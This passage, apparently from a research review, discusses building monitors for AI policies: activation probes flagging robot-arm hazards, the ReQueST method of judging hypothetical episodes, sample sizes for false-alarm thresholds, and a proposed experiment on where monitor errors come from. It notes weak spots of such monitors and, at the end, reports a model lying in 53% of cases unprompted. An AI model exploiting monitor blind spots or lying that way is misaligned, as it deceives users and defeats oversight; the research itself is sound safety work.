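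Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average per-moment AUROC of 78% on a real robot arm, but their figures for the six tasks average 72%. The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans, with an AUROC of 26%. They suggest that a few spilled beans may be too small in the image to change the policy's activations much. They give no rates at a fixed threshold for the real arm.

Working faster than the demonstrators never sets off the score, which is useful for monitoring a stronger policy. But speed can delay a correct alarm. Suppose the warehouse operators take 20 seconds per lift and the threshold is 0.2. If an arm moving at their speed gets stuck halfway, after 10 seconds, the alarm sounds 4 seconds later. If an arm twice as fast gets stuck halfway, after 5 seconds, the alarm sounds 9 seconds later. The developer could correct this by timing some of the new policy's successful lifts.

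### Judging behaviour that has not happened

An older proposal is to show people behaviour that no agent has produced yet. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their method ReQueST. DAgger and the reweighting of old reward data both start from behaviour that some policy has already produced, whereas ReQueST works as follows:

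1. Train a model of the environment on recordings, so that it can predict what each action leads to.
2. Use this model to construct hypothetical episodes for a person to judge.
3. Have the person label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and train a reward model on the labels.
4. Construct new episodes with the updated reward model, and repeat until the person is satisfied with its judgements.

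The method looks for four types of episode: ones the reward model is unsure about, ones it rates highly, ones it rates as bad, and ones unlike any it has seen. The highly rated episodes are useful because some of them will be bad. A person can correct these mistakes before a policy learns to exploit them. For each type, the method searches for the episode τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how well the episode fits the type, and p is the episode's probability under the model of the environment. Increasing λ makes episodes more realistic but allows fewer strange cases.

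In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in a corner far from the trap and then had to start in the corner next to the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state although the agent had never visited one, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels of real behaviour from the first corner failed 75% of the time.

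This result came under favourable conditions. A program supplied the labels, and the researchers wrote the map's rules of movement into the model instead of having it learn them. When the agent was tested from the corner where it had trained, labels of real behaviour worked as well as ReQueST or better. In a car-racing game, strange episodes were hard to interpret, so the researchers kept the episodes realistic. ReQueST still did better there than labels of real behaviour, even though training and testing used the same range of starting positions.

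ReQueST could produce examples of fast swings across the walkway from any angle before the warehouse policy runs, if the simulator models the arm's motion accurately. It could not show whether a two-box grip will hold if the simulator has no data on such grips. People also have to recognise the danger in the examples, and Reddy and colleagues name public transport management and long courses of drug treatment as cases where they may not.

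### Hazards made in advance, safe behaviour from the policy

A developer might be able to combine the two sources, taking safe examples from the new policy and making hazardous ones in advance. A new policy produces plenty of safe behaviour as soon as it runs under supervision, but hazards are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that probes can learn from very few examples of the target behaviour if they have many ordinary ones. However, its test with data from another source was spam detection, which is easy for current models. The researchers also had a language model write more spam to fill out the set, and some of those messages were nearly identical.

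The policy's own safe behaviour is also the right material for setting the threshold. Gao calculates how much a developer needs for a false alarm rate of at most α, with at most a probability δ of being wrong:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

A 5% rate with 95% confidence requires m = 59 independent safe cases. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs, which is enough only for an average guarantee. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had 23 safe cases, too few even for a 10% rate, which requires 29. Gao's procedure returned no threshold, even though the probe had an AUROC of 87.4%.

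If every hazardous example is scripted and every safe one comes from the policy, a probe can score perfectly just by distinguishing scripted examples from real ones. The scripted data therefore need to include safe examples written in the same way as the hazardous ones.

The studies so far differ in their models, kinds of hazard and thresholds, so they can't show how much of a monitor's error comes from using another policy's behaviour and how much from missing kinds of hazard. An experiment could separate the two:

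1. Choose a task with several kinds of hazard and a reliable way to check for harm, and run a new policy on it.
2. Build three training sets of equal size. One contains only examples made in advance, one only the new policy's behaviour, and one combines advance examples with the policy's safe behaviour.
3. Train a monitor on each set, then train it again with one kind of hazard left out, and repeat this for every kind.
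4. Set all thresholds on the same safe episodes from the new policy, then measure misses and false alarms on fresh episodes in which nobody has told the policy to misbehave.

If the monitor trained on the policy's own behaviour misses fewer hazards of familiar kinds, that behaviour is worth waiting for. If all three monitors miss the kind left out of training, developers would gain more from thinking of new kinds of hazard than from collecting more of the policy's behaviour. If the monitor trained on the combined set does as well as the one trained on the policy's own behaviour, a developer could prepare the hazards before release and would need only a short supervised run to collect safe episodes.

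The experiment needs a few hundred natural hazards. If one episode in 1,000 is hazardous, collecting 300 hazards would take about 300,000 episodes, which is realistic only in simulation. It would be easier to start with lies. In the incentive study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% of cases without being instructed to, so about 570 conversations would be enough to collect 300 lies.
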